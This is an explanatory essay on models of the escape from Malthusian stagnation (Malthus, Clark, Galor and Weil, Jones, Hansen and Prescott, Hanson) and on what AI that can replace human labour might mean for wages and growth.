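# Models of the escape from Malthusian stagnation and what they imply for AI and economic growth

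## The Malthusian economy and Gregory Clark's account of its end

For most of human history, better technology led to more people and hardly any rise in income per person. This changed about two hundred years ago, first in Britain and then in a widening group of countries. In *The Sixteen-Page Economic History of the World*, the opening chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that the richest economies are now ten to twenty times wealthier than the average in 1800. Economists have built several models of how the old pattern ended. These models are also relevant to future growth, because a pattern that changed once could change again. Some researchers, including Tom Davidson, think that AI able to replace human labour might cause such a change.

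Any such argument needs an account of the old pattern and why it lasted so long. The standard account goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798.

### The Malthusian model

The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that production needs a fixed factor, an input such as land that people cannot make more of. The second is that population rises with income, because better-fed people have more children or fewer of their children die.

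Write output as Y = A × N^β × T^(1−β), where A is technology, N is population (everyone works) and T is land. The exponents β and 1−β measure how strongly output responds to labour and to land. Take β = 2/3, set the fixed quantity of land to 1, and divide by N. Income per person is then

y = A × N^(−1/3).

If A rises by 10%, income per person also rises by 10% at first. Births then outnumber deaths, so the population grows and each person has less land to work with. This continues until N^(1/3) has also risen by 10%, which happens when N has grown by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33. The country ends up with about 33% more people and 33% more output, so income per person is back where it was. Economists call this a Malthusian regime, in which population growth absorbs the gains in output and income per person stays roughly constant.

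A single invention therefore raises income only temporarily. Steady progress supports a permanently higher income, but not a rising one. For income to stay constant while A keeps growing, population must grow three times as fast as A, and it grows that fast only if income is somewhat above the level at which births equal deaths.

Nothing so far explains where A comes from. Ideas are nonrival, meaning one person's use of an idea leaves it fully available to everyone else. A field can feed only a limited number of people, but a better crop rotation can be used on every field at once. This allows an ideas feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people find more ideas. In the example, the extra 33% of people would include some extra inventors, so the next rise in A would come sooner.

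The loop can speed up population growth for a very long time without making anyone richer. For income to take off, either technology has to improve faster than population grows, or people have to stop having more children as they get richer. The second change happened in the demographic transition, when death rates and then birth rates fell from high levels to low ones, and richer societies came to have fewer children.

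### Clark's diagram and his evidence

Clark presents the model as a two-part diagram with income per person on the horizontal axis of both parts. In the upper part, the birth rate rises with income and the death rate falls. Population is constant only at the income where the two lines cross. The lower part shows the technology schedule, a downward-sloping curve along which a larger population means a lower income. Better technology shifts this curve outward, and population then grows until income returns to the level where the birth and death lines cross. In the long run, technology therefore affects only the size of the population, because the birth and death lines alone determine income.

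In this model, anything that raises the death rate at every level of income moves the crossing point to the right, so the survivors end up richer. Clark accepts this, arguing that war, disorder and bad sanitation raised living standards before 1800, and he thinks filthy cities helped to keep English and Dutch incomes high. When the economist Bryan Caplan objected, Clark answered in *Clark right on Malthus!* that most causes of death had no effect on production, and that even one that damaged technology would still leave incomes higher in equilibrium. Within the model he is right, because the technology schedule does not affect where the two upper lines cross. But Voth (2008), in *Clark's intellectual Sudoku*, points out that although higher death rates may raise incomes, few would call that a gain in well-being.

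Clark claims that the average person in 1800 lived no better than the average person of 100,000 BC. He argues that life expectancy was thirty to thirty-five years at both dates, and that people were taller in the Stone Age, which suggests better food or less childhood disease. He infers from slow population growth that technology before 1800 typically improved by well under 0.05% a year, about a thirtieth of the modern rate.

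English wages provide the closest thing to a test of the Malthusian model. Clark compiled a series of building workers' wages going back to the thirteenth century. Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose between 1300 and 1450, while plague reduced the population, and fell between 1450 and 1600 as the population recovered. Even Caplan, in *Malthusian Myopia*, accepts the short-run half of the mechanism, citing Clark's evidence that when plagues halved England's population, the survivors' living standards roughly doubled.

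### Survival of the richest

The model explains the trap but not the escape, and Clark's explanation of the escape is much more contentious. He and Gillian Hamilton studied English wills, which record a man's property and his surviving children. The richest men had about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. The economy was barely growing, so there were not enough good positions for all these heirs, and many of them moved down the social scale. Merchants' sons became petty traders, and the sons of large landowners became smallholders.

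Clark thinks that the children of the rich who moved down the social scale took their families' habits with them, so that between 1250 and 1800 patience, hard work, ingenuity and education spread through English society by descent, "at least culturally and perhaps also genetically". His evidence includes falling interest rates and murder rates, longer working hours, and the spread of literacy and numeracy. He thinks other countries changed in the same way but more slowly, because their elites had fewer children to move down. The samurai of Tokugawa Japan, for instance, averaged little more than one son each.

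Clark holds that England already had the institutions economists usually recommend for growth by 1200. In his account, a change in institutions that reward invention, which matters a great deal in Charles Jones's model, therefore cannot have triggered the escape from stagnation. Oded Galor and David Weil give schooling a leading role, but Clark has it spreading along with the other habits. He credits a 2002 paper by Galor and Omar Moav with suggesting the selection mechanism.

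Clark's account also needs the demographic transition, since without it the gains in efficiency would again have gone into population growth. He is less definite about what caused the transition, which is a sizeable gap in a theory of the escape. According to a review on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, *Gregory Clark's Farewell to Alms* (2007), he leans towards falling infant mortality and the rising status of women but never gives a final verdict.

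### Objections and replies

The book sold 25,000 hardback copies in under a year, and the *European Review of Economic History* published four reviews and a reply in its *Symposium on Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms* (2008). In a separate article, *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms*, Robert Allen divided the book into six claims to compare with the evidence, including unchanging living standards and the "biological" spread of middle-class values. Clark titled his reply to the symposium *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history*, which suggests that he was most concerned to defend the book's Malthusian argument.

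On living standards, Voth looked at the inventories of eighteenth-century Essex paupers, who were poor enough to seek parish support, and found that 95% of their households had chairs, 46% had things for making tea, and 20% had a clock or watch. *The Malthus delusion* (Persson, 2008) cites estimates that put even Roman incomes at more than twice subsistence and English incomes in 1688 at about three and a half times subsistence.

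Clark has a reasonable answer to part of this. His model ties income to the level at which births match deaths, which need not be near starvation, and he says that most societies before 1800 limited their fertility and lived well above the bare minimum. High incomes are therefore compatible with the model. A rising trend is harder for him to explain, and there is some evidence of one. Persson thinks it plausible that towns in parts of Europe grew from 5% to 20% of the population after the eleventh century. He calculates that, in a closed economy, farm workers must have become more than three times as productive for this to happen. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, object that Clark's income figures start from daily wages and assume that people always worked the same number of days a year. Their own estimates, built up from output, show English income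 per person growing slowly from the late thirteenth century. The claim of no progress at all in 100,000 years therefore looks too strong, though it is much safer to say that nothing before 1800 resembled the growth after it.

Persson also doubts the mechanism itself. He notes that in Clark's own English data, fertility rises with income, as the theory predicts, but the relationship is not statistically significant, and mortality, if anything, rises with income when it should fall. In a model that Persson built with Peter Skott in the 1980s, permanent technical progress keeps income permanently above subsistence, as in the steady-progress case described earlier. Clark's flat line is then a special case in which progress is too sporadic to have this effect.

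The inheritance claim fared worst under criticism. Voth calls its evidence slender because the data cover only parts of England between 1585 and 1638. He adds that Clark compares the European rich with Asian *noblemen*. He points out that English nobles did not have especially many surviving children either, and that rich Chinese men often kept concubines, partly to have more sons. A like-for-like comparison might well reverse the result.

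McCloskey (2008), in *'You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me'*, sets out Clark's theory as a causal chain in which the rich have more children, their values spread, people become more patient and inventive, and everyone grows rich. She argues that Clark documents the two ends of the chain but never calculates how strong any of the links are. The strength of the first link depends on how faithfully children copy their parents. Suppose a tenth of the population is thrifty and leaves twice as many surviving children as everybody else. If every child turns out exactly like its parents, the thrifty are a majority within four generations. If only half of their children do, and nobody else picks up the habit, the thrifty share slowly shrinks, because the lapses cancel the extra births and add to the rest of the population.

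Clark's theory also depends on how much people copy those outside their families. McCloskey observes that useful habits also spread through schools, printed books and the many handbooks for young men in business, in which case the family sizes of the rich hardly matter. She adds that Irish migrants became good mill workers when they crossed to England, without centuries of selection behind them. Clark lists among the symposium's charges that he had revived "discredited and dangerous social Darwinism". The more ordinary problem with the theory is that, although the rich may have had more surviving children, it is still mostly conjecture that this led to an industrial revolution.

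### English productivity since 1250

Much of this dispute depends on when technology began to improve steadily and how fast population responded. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate both. They start from the same downward-sloping relation between wages and population as in the worked example. They infer a change in technology when the whole curve shifts, rather than when wages move along it. They have data on wages (Clark's own series, in the main case) and population, so they need only the slope of the curve to calculate A.

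The first estimate of the slope uses the Black Death, which killed people for reasons unrelated to the economy. The working-paper version, *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), compares the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because landlords had just obtained a law to hold wages down. The estimated slope is 0.70, about twice as steep as the 1/3 in the worked example. With that slope, a 10% improvement in technology would eventually support only about 15% more people.

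The main finding is that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. The starting date is uncertain. The simple version of the model gives a 60% probability that growth began before 1640, and about 73% that it began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Still, these dates fit poorly with the view that the constitutional settlement of 1688 started growth. The researchers suggest looking at the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and overseas trade, but do not claim to have shown that any of these was the cause.

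The result partly supports Clark, who had rejected the idea of a sudden break around 1800 and named 1600 as one defensible date. But his own productivity series shows England no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find a 95% rise between 1500 and 1850. Three and a half centuries of zero growth also fit poorly with his theory that economic virtues were accumulating all along. Clark could answer that these virtues had to pass some threshold before productivity could grow, but that would make the theory harder to test.

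Population responded weakly to income. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. The lower figure assumes that people worked the same number of days every year, and its margin of error includes zero. After a plague, wages and population took 115 or 356 years to get halfway back to normal, depending on the assumptions. The return to the old income in the worked example would therefore take centuries, and a few generations could spend their whole lives with incomes well above the long-run level. Persson's complaint about weak evidence for the mechanism looks largely justified, but the mechanism was still present. In the version that lets days worked vary, the same weak response accounts for most of the growth in England's population from 6 million in 1740 to nearly 20 million in 1860.

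The estimates also suggest a way out of the trap that does not depend on family size. A fixed factor such as land limits an economy only to the extent that production depends on it. Steam power ran on coal instead of on land that grew wood and fodder, and the exponent on land fell from 0.49 before industrialisation to 0.22 by 1860. With the new exponent, productivity growth of 6% a decade would have raised wages eighteenfold in the long run even without the demographic transition, compared with fourfold under the old exponent. Clark's vagueness about why fertility fell may therefore matter less than his reviewers supposed.

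### Horses and workers that can be copied

Clark is struck by how well unskilled workers fared as the Malthusian economy ended. Owners of land and capital typically received half or more of national income in preindustrial farming societies, but normally receive under a quarter in modern economies. He uses the horse to show that workers could have fared worse. Britain had a million working horses in the early nineteenth century. By 1914 most had gone, because engines did the same work more cheaply and owners sent horses to slaughter once they earned less than their keep. Clark warns that nothing in the record so far guarantees that growth will continue to benefit human workers as much.

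The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out a version of that worry in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), which imagines "uploads", software copies of particular human brains that can do whatever the originals could. An uploaded contract lawyer might be willing to be copied as long as each copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copies would need no childhood or law school. She would keep making them until the pay of contract lawyers fell to the lowest she would accept, and one such lawyer would be enough to bring it down for the whole profession. This is Malthus's mechanism, but it would work much faster, because copies could appear as fast as factories turn out the hardware, whereas human population took centuries to respond to higher wages.

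Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* turned the idea into a growth model. As long as computers only assist people, wages rise with output. Once machines can fully replace workers, human and machine labour add together and earn the same wage. Investors build machine workers until that wage only just covers the cost of one, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halved every two years, wages would too. In his example, output grows by 45% a year, compared with 4.3% before.

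Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, applies the Malthusian argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. If labour and machinery both double while land and energy do not, output less than doubles and the wage falls. Barnett thinks better technology could outweigh this effect for many years, but not forever, because productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. In the Malthusian economy, wages could not stay below human subsistence because hunger would shrink the workforce. With AGI, the lower limit on wages is the cost of running a machine. Barnett puts the chance of human wages dropping below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within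 100.

The argument applies to human pay only if several conditions hold. The machines must be able to do a whole job, since a machine that does half of it can make the person doing the other half more valuable. Hardware must also be plentiful. Copying software costs almost nothing, but running it costs more, and while chips are scarce their owners can charge well above running cost. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) has wages converging to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work, meaning what that computing could earn elsewhere. That sets a ceiling on pay, which is low only if computing is cheap. Customers may also want a human to provide some services. In Hanson's model, lasting demand of that kind is enough to make human wages rise with output again.

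Comparative advantage does not guarantee that human work would pay enough to buy food. The common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something shows only that there would still be work for them, which Barnett accepts.

Low wages need not mean poverty, either. Unlike horses, people own land, houses and shares, and can vote for transfers. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people would live on investments and other income. Hanson's model allows the same outcome, provided humans keep a constant fraction of all capital. The model doesn't cover how they would divide that fraction, and someone with no property would depend entirely on what others chose to share.

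## Galor and Weil's model: how population growth and schooling end stagnation

Clark never settled why people stopped having more children as they grew richer. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997; final version 2000), Galor and Weil offer an answer that also explains the end of stagnation. In their model, a growing population slowly speeds up technological progress until schooling becomes worth its cost. Schooling then speeds up progress further, and parents who pay for more of it eventually have fewer children. Population growth during the stagnation is therefore enough to end it without an outside shock.

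### How parents divide their time

The economy makes everything from land and labour:

Y = H^β × (A × T)^(1−β).

A and T are technology and land, as before, and H is labour, adjusted for skill. There is no capital, and nobody owns the land, so workers keep all they produce. Galor and Weil simplify the model this way to keep the algebra manageable, and they think adding capital would not change the results qualitatively. Technology multiplies land here, whereas in the earlier worked example it multiplied all output, so a 10% improvement in A eventually supports 10% more people instead of 33%.

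Each adult divides one unit of time between work and raising children, and must first earn enough to subsist. Beyond that, adults care about their own consumption and their children's total earning power, which is the number of children times what each could earn. Poor parents have to work most of the time to feed themselves, and give the rest of their time to their children. As pay rises, they can feed themselves with less work, so they spend more time on children until they reach the largest share of time they want to spend. After that, they spend any extra income on consumption.

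The number of children per parent is

n = s / (q + v × e),

where s is the share of the parent's time that goes on children, q is the basic time cost of a child, e is the schooling each child gets, and v is the time cost of one unit of schooling. Each child has only one parent in the model, so n = 1 keeps the population constant.

Suppose raising a child without schooling takes 0.15 of a parent's time, and each unit of schooling takes another 0.1. In the Malthusian regime, parents spend 0.15 of their time on children and give them no schooling, so each parent has 0.15 / 0.15 = 1.0 child. Incomes then rise until the share of time spent on children reaches its ceiling, here 0.2, and each parent has 0.2 / 0.15 = 1.33 children. Galor and Weil call this the Post-Malthusian regime, in which income and population grow together. In the Modern Growth regime, parents still spend 0.2 of their time on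 children but give each child 0.5 units of schooling. Each child now takes 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 of a parent's time, so the number of children per parent falls back to 1.0.

With these numbers, even a small rise in income produces a population boom. A parent who spends 15% of their time on children needs the other 85% to earn subsistence. If pay rises by about 6%, 80% is enough, which leaves 20% for children. At 15% per child, that allows 1.33 children per parent, so the population grows by a third every generation, or about 1.2% a year if a generation lasts 25 years.

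### When schooling pays

Parents start paying for schooling when technology changes quickly. Galor and Weil take this reasoning from Theodore Schultz, an economist who studied traditional farming. School adds little where methods have stayed the same for generations, because children learn what they need by watching their parents. But when methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and people who can judge new methods do better. Galor and Weil cite a 1996 study by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, who found that new farming technology in India's green revolution raised the return to schooling, and that enrolment rose in response.

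In the model, parents want as much earning power as possible from the time they spend on children. In the example, a tenth of a unit of schooling increases the time each child takes from 0.15 to 0.16, or by nearly 7%, so parents choose it only if it raises the child's earning power by more than that. When technology improves slowly, it does not, and parents choose no schooling. Above a threshold rate of progress, they choose some, and the faster technology improves, the more they choose.

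Income does not affect this decision, which is the model's main novelty. In most earlier theories, parents began having fewer, better-educated children because they had become rich. In this model, a rich society with static technology would have large families and no schools until population growth made it poor again.

### Why stagnation lasts for millennia and then ends

The rate of progress depends on the size of the population, through the ideas feedback loop, and on how educated people are. Progress continues slowly even when nobody goes to school.

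Suppose schooling becomes worthwhile once technology improves by 5% a generation, and a small, unschooled population improves it by only 1%. The population then also grows by 1% a generation, and income per person stays constant. If plague kills a third of the people, the population recovers in the usual Malthusian way. If some families send their children to school for a while, technology improves a little faster but still by less than 5% a generation, so the next generation of parents has no reason to continue. The economy can return to the Malthusian steady state after either disturbance.

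Slow population growth eventually ends the steady state without schooling. At 1% a generation, the population takes about 70 generations to double, but as it grows, progress rises to 2% and later to 3%. Income and schooling stay the same during this period. Once the population is large enough to push progress past 5% without any schooling, parents are better off buying some, and the old steady state no longer exists. More schooling then speeds up progress, which makes schooling more valuable, until both settle at a much higher level.

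For a range of population sizes before that point, both stagnation and growth are possible, and a large enough shock could tip a stagnant economy into growth early. Galor and Weil set this possibility aside. In *Unified Growth Theory*, Galor (2025) argues that a large shock does not explain the escape well, because productivity rose only gradually in the early Industrial Revolution. He compares the process to heating a kettle, where the water looks calm until it boils.

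After the take-off, faster technological progress affects family size in two opposite ways. Higher pay lets parents spend more time raising children, but schooling also becomes more valuable, which raises the time parents put into each child. The first effect is stronger while people are still close to subsistence, so population growth speeds up. Once parents spend as much of their time on children as they are willing to, higher pay no longer increases family size, and more schooling means fewer children.

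Income per person does not rise in the middle regime, because parents take all their gains as time with their children, which does not count as output. Galor and Weil admit this in a footnote and regard it as a side effect of having parents provide all the schooling themselves. If parents paid teachers, measured income would rise.

The model also leaves open whether the population grows, shrinks or stays constant after the transition, though it does predict that population growth falls. With the ceiling at 0.2, the outcome depends on how much schooling parents choose. In the example, 0.5 units happens to give exactly one child per parent. With 0.3 units, parents would have 1.11 children each and the population would keep growing, while with 0.7 units they would have 0.91 and it would shrink. A growing population would keep speeding up technological progress, and a shrinking one would slow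 it down. Galor and Weil note that growth could settle at a constant rate if technological progress depended on how fast the population grows instead of how large it is, as Charles Jones has argued.

### The European record

Galor and Weil's figures for Europe show a long middle period like the one in the model. Total output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% between 1700 and 1820. Population growth absorbed two thirds of the increase in both periods, so income per person grew by only 0.1% and then 0.2% a year. In Western Europe, population growth was still 40% as large as output growth between 1820 and 1870, but only 20% as large between 1929 and 1990.

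Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. Fertility peaked only in 1871, after schooling had more than doubled. In England, annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century. The model allows for this delay between the rise in schooling and the fall in births, because higher pay at first raises births by more than the cost of schooling lowers them.

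This is encouraging, but Galor and Weil built the model to fit this history, so the match is not much of a test. The delay also leaves room for other causes, some of which Galor includes in his later account. Longer lives gave people more years to benefit from an education, and as women's wages caught up with men's, mothers gave up more income when they spent time on children.

### Why regions escaped at different times

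Galor has since expanded the model into a research programme he calls unified growth theory. Its central requirement is that a single model produce the stagnation, the escape, the fall in fertility and modern growth without changing its assumptions. In *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, Galor (2026) uses this requirement to assess the work on growth through innovation that won Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. He thinks such work explains growth in the most advanced economies well, but argues that in most countries the start of modern growth depended less on inventing new technologies than on schooling, falling fertility and social adaptation.

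Galor's work with Omar Moav, which Clark credited, adds a second feedback loop. In this loop, parents who were slightly more inclined to invest in each child had richer children and, eventually, more descendants, so the inclination spread and technology improved faster. Galor's best evidence comes from the genealogies of nearly half a million descendants of settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Settlers with moderate fertility had more descendants after four generations than the most fertile ones, because their children were more likely to survive, marry and learn to read. This link is better documented than most in Clark's chain, but the evidence does not show that children inherited the inclination or that its spread made anyone more inventive.

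Galor's book for general readers, *The Journey of Humanity* (2022), tries to explain why some regions escaped stagnation so much earlier than others, which the 2000 model mostly leaves aside. He argues that the same process ran everywhere, but faster where societies protected property, traded more, spread knowledge and planned for the future. He traces these differences back to geography. Land suited to large plantations, for example, often led to institutions that enriched a few people and neglected schooling. Places with many useful plants and animals took up farming early and gained a technological head start, although Galor thinks this advantage faded in the modern era, when specialising in agriculture brought few technological benefits. His most disputed claim is that a moderate degree of diversity within a population is best for prosperity, because diversity helps innovation but weakens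 social cohesion.

Trade then widened the gaps. Industrial countries specialised in goods that needed skilled workers, which raised the return to schooling and made fertility fall sooner. Their trading partners specialised in goods that needed unskilled workers, so parents there had less reason to pay for schooling, and more of those countries' gains from trade went into population growth.

These additions answer the objection that, if a large population speeds up progress, China might have been expected to escape before Britain. But they also make the theory harder to refute, because institutions, culture, geography, diversity and colonial history could together explain almost any order of escape. Galor and Weil were more cautious in 2000, when they said that their model did not fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology and medicine without first having a large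 population of inventors. Galor now argues that imported technology raised the demand for schooling in those countries too, so the second half of the mechanism still operated there.

### Tests of the theory

The best-known test of the model, Quamrul Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), compares countries between the years 1 and 1500, before the escape from stagnation. The model predicts that places with better technology or more productive land had more people in this period but no higher incomes. Because dense populations could have caused the better technology, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication, which affected how early a region took up farming. They found that better technology and more productive land strongly increased population density but had no significant effect on income per person. The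 density result is more convincing, because income estimates for the period are rough and cover few countries, so they could easily hide a real effect. Malthus's model makes the same prediction without schooling, so the test provides little evidence about how stagnation ended.

Evidence from Prussia bears more directly on the role of schooling. In *The trade-off between fertility and education*, Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann (2010) studied 334 Prussian counties in 1849, before fertility fell. They found that counties with more schooling had fewer children, and that each affected the other. To isolate the effect of schooling, they used differences in landownership and in distance from Wittenberg, where Luther's Reformation began and spread an emphasis on reading the Bible. Counties with more schooling in 1849 also had a larger fall in fertility between 1880 and 1905.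 This is good evidence that parents traded off the number of children against their schooling, but not that technological change made them do it, because religion and landownership are different causes from the one in the model.

The theory has most trouble with that missing link, particularly in Britain. The early cotton mills employed large numbers of unskilled workers, many of them children, and England made schooling compulsory only in 1880, more than a century after the first mills opened. In *Human capital formation during the first industrial revolution* (2020), Alexandra de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Jacob Weisdorf compared English counties by the number of steam engines installed by 1800. Counties with more engines had a larger share of skilled workers, but lower literacy and school enrolment. Galor cites this study as evidence that technology and skill went together in early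 industrial England. It supports him on workplace skills, but it is evidence against him on primary schooling, which is what parents pay for in the model.

Galor replies that his and Weil's mechanism requires only that new technology makes education more useful while people are still adapting to it. They had already accepted in 2000 that parts of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled labour in the long run. In his 2025 survey, Galor adds that the demand for schooling was modest at first and grew as industrialisation went on. He also points to France and Germany, where the evidence supports him more. In Prussia, for instance, counties with more basic education industrialised faster outside textiles.

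The replies work fairly well for the later nineteenth century, when schooling spread and fertility fell, but less so for the earlier decades in which Britain pulled ahead. In the model, population growth alone could explain that early acceleration, but schooling would then have strengthened an escape that had already begun.

France is also hard for the theory to explain, because its fertility began to fall in the mid-eighteenth century, nearly a hundred years before the rest of Western Europe and well before mass schooling. Galor accepts the usual cultural explanation for this early decline and uses his theory to explain only the steeper decline after 1870. He also holds that falling fertility was what freed growth from the Malthusian trap, citing a study of 21 developed economies. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates for England suggest that the fall in fertility may not have been essential.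 Galor and Weil's model cannot represent the other means of escape, a falling dependence on land, because it keeps the exponent on land fixed.

### Galor on AI

In the 2025 survey, Galor discusses AI mainly in connection with shrinking populations. He thinks fertility could stay below replacement permanently, but doubts that this would bring collapse or end technological progress. Fewer workers would give firms more reason to adopt AI, AI could improve health care enough to let older people work longer, and it could speed up innovation even as the population shrank. The last point departs considerably from the 2000 model, in which a shrinking population slows progress.

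Galor (2026) goes much further in *The Third Great Transition*, proposing that AI will bring a third transformation on the scale of the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He also tries to explain why advances in AI have not yet accelerated productivity growth across the economy. In his theory, AI advances have diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier, so the growth rates of AI capability and technological knowledge converge. Productivity growth can therefore look steady for a long time while the level of AI capability keeps rising towards a threshold at which AI can innovate autonomously. Beyond that threshold, the existing steady growth path disappears, and self-improving AI moves the economy either to a much higher steady growth rate or to growth that keeps accelerating.

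This closely resembles the 2000 model, with AI capability building up in place of population. As in that model, productivity figures alone cannot show whether a sudden change is coming. If Galor is right, today's steady productivity growth could precede such a change, but growth could be equally steady in an economy with no threshold ahead. Measuring how much research AI can do without people would give more direct evidence.

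## Charles Jones's model and whether the Industrial Revolution was inevitable

In Galor and Weil's model, progress becomes fast once parents start paying for schooling. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 2001) leaves out schooling and explains the escape from stagnation by the ideas feedback loop together with better rewards for inventors. Jones also specifies how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, so we can work out when the loop accelerates growth.

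### The model

The first of Jones's two core equations describes output:

Y = A^σ × L^β × T^(1−β).

L is the number of people producing goods, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. The second equation describes research:

new ideas per period = δ × R^λ × A^φ.

R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas, because some people duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries help people make new ones, and negative if people have already found the easy ideas and the rest are harder to find. Jones sets λ to 3/4, φ to 1/2, σ to 1 and β to 2/3.

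"Researchers" here means anyone who spends time looking for better methods, including a farmer trying out a new plough. People move between research and ordinary work until both pay the same, so the number of researchers depends on the share of output that inventors receive.

As in Galor and Weil's model, when wages are very low, a raise frees some of parents' time for children, so fertility rises. At high wages, parents can easily meet their subsistence needs, but each hour with a child costs them more in lost pay. Jones assumes that people are fairly willing to give up children for consumption, so this higher cost eventually outweighs the extra income and fertility falls. Death rates also fall as consumption rises. Population growth therefore speeds up as a society leaves subsistence and slows later.

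Incomes take off when population can no longer grow three times as fast as technology, A. World population growth has never been much above 2% a year, so incomes rise once technology improves by more than about 0.7% a year.

### When growth accelerates

While income stays at subsistence, population is proportional to A^(σ/(1−β)), which with Jones's values is A³. If a fixed share of people do research, the number of researchers rises in the same proportion. Dividing the research equation by A then gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to

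A^(λσ/(1−β) − (1−φ)).

The first term in the exponent reflects the extra researchers that better technology supports. The second reflects the greater number of new ideas that a larger stock of ideas needs to grow by the same percentage. Growth accelerates if the first term is larger. With Jones's values the exponent is 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75, so each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by about 3.4.

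This is a case of increasing returns to accumulable inputs. An accumulable input is one whose quantity rises when output rises, which in a Malthusian economy includes people. Returns are increasing if doubling all such inputs more than doubles output with land fixed. In Jones's model, doubling both people and ideas multiplies output by about 3.2. When λ is 1 and φ is 0, growth accelerates if σ + β exceeds 1, which is also the condition for increasing returns. When φ is negative, acceleration requires more strongly increasing returns.

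φ therefore matters a great deal, but nobody can observe it for the distant past. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues studied American research since the 1930s, and their results imply a φ of about −2.1 with λ at 1. The exponent is then 1/(1−β) − 3.1, which is positive only if land's share is below about 0.32. With a share of 1/3, doubling A would reduce its growth rate by about 7%. With 0.49, Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate for England before industrialisation, it would cut the growth rate by about half. Jones's 2001 values still give acceleration at 0.49, though weaker.

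So whether the Malthusian economy was accelerating at all depends partly on whether modern American research is a good guide to invention in places like ancient Egypt. It may well not be, because modern researchers mostly improve technologies that many others have already worked on, while early farmers had few earlier ideas to build on and many easy ones left to find.

### The simulation from 25,000 BC

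Jones ran the model from 25,000 BC, when the world had about 3.3 million people, to the end of the twentieth century. The number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold over that period. He breaks this increase down into factors of 108 from the larger population, 245 from the larger share of output paid to inventors, and 4 from the larger stock of earlier ideas. On a logarithmic scale, the inventors' share accounts for nearly half of the increase and population for about two fifths.

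In the 1999 working paper version of *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones called the rise in this share "the single most important factor" in the transition to modern growth. The published version adds "arguably". In the simulation, modern growth arrives more than 300 years later without the share's twentieth-century rise.

Jones concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable in his model, though its date depended on institutions. The ideas feedback loop would eventually have produced one even if inventors were poorly rewarded. Clark objects that England already had good institutions by 1200. This objection is weaker against Jones's model, where the change in institutions matters mostly in the twentieth century, but it still makes it hard to credit institutions with the earlier acceleration around 1800.

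The model's weak point is the inventors' share. Jones has no record of what inventors earned in the Bronze Age, so he infers the share by choosing values that make the model fit the population data. Anything else that made research more productive, such as printing, schooling or the scientific method, therefore appears in the results as a larger share for inventors. The factor of 245 is better read as the part of the increase that population and earlier ideas do not explain. Property rights may account for much of it, but the simulation cannot show that they do.

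### Smooth acceleration or sudden jumps

In Jones's account, growth sped up gradually over thousands of years. The main alternative is that it jumped from one regime to another.

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, model such a jump with two ways of making the same good. Family farms use land, labour and capital, while factories use only labour and capital. The model assumes that productivity rises at a constant rate in both, without explaining why. At first, factories are too unproductive to run at a profit. But wages and the return on capital stay constant in the farm economy, so the productivity a factory needs to break even stays constant too. If factories must become ten times as productive, and they improve by 10% a generation, the first one opens after 25 generations. Workers and capital then start moving out of farming, and incomes rise.

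Hansen and Prescott prove that the switch must come eventually if factory productivity grows at all, as long as institutions do not block new technology. The declining importance of land fits their model well. They report that American farmland was worth 88% of a year's national output in 1870 and 9% in 1990. Bouscasse and colleagues found a similar decline in England's dependence on land. However, the model assumes the technological progress that Jones tries to explain. It also implies that population grew at a constant rate throughout the Malthusian period.

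By contrast, the historical estimates collected by Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, show world population growing by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Kremer's model is close to a special case of Jones's with λ and φ both equal to 1, in which a world with twice as many people grows twice as fast.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) allows for several jumps. Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of "modes", each growing at its own constant rate. In his preferred version, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best smoothly accelerating curve, which reaches infinite output in 2004. Some of this improvement is to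 be expected, because Hanson's model has more adjustable parameters than that curve.

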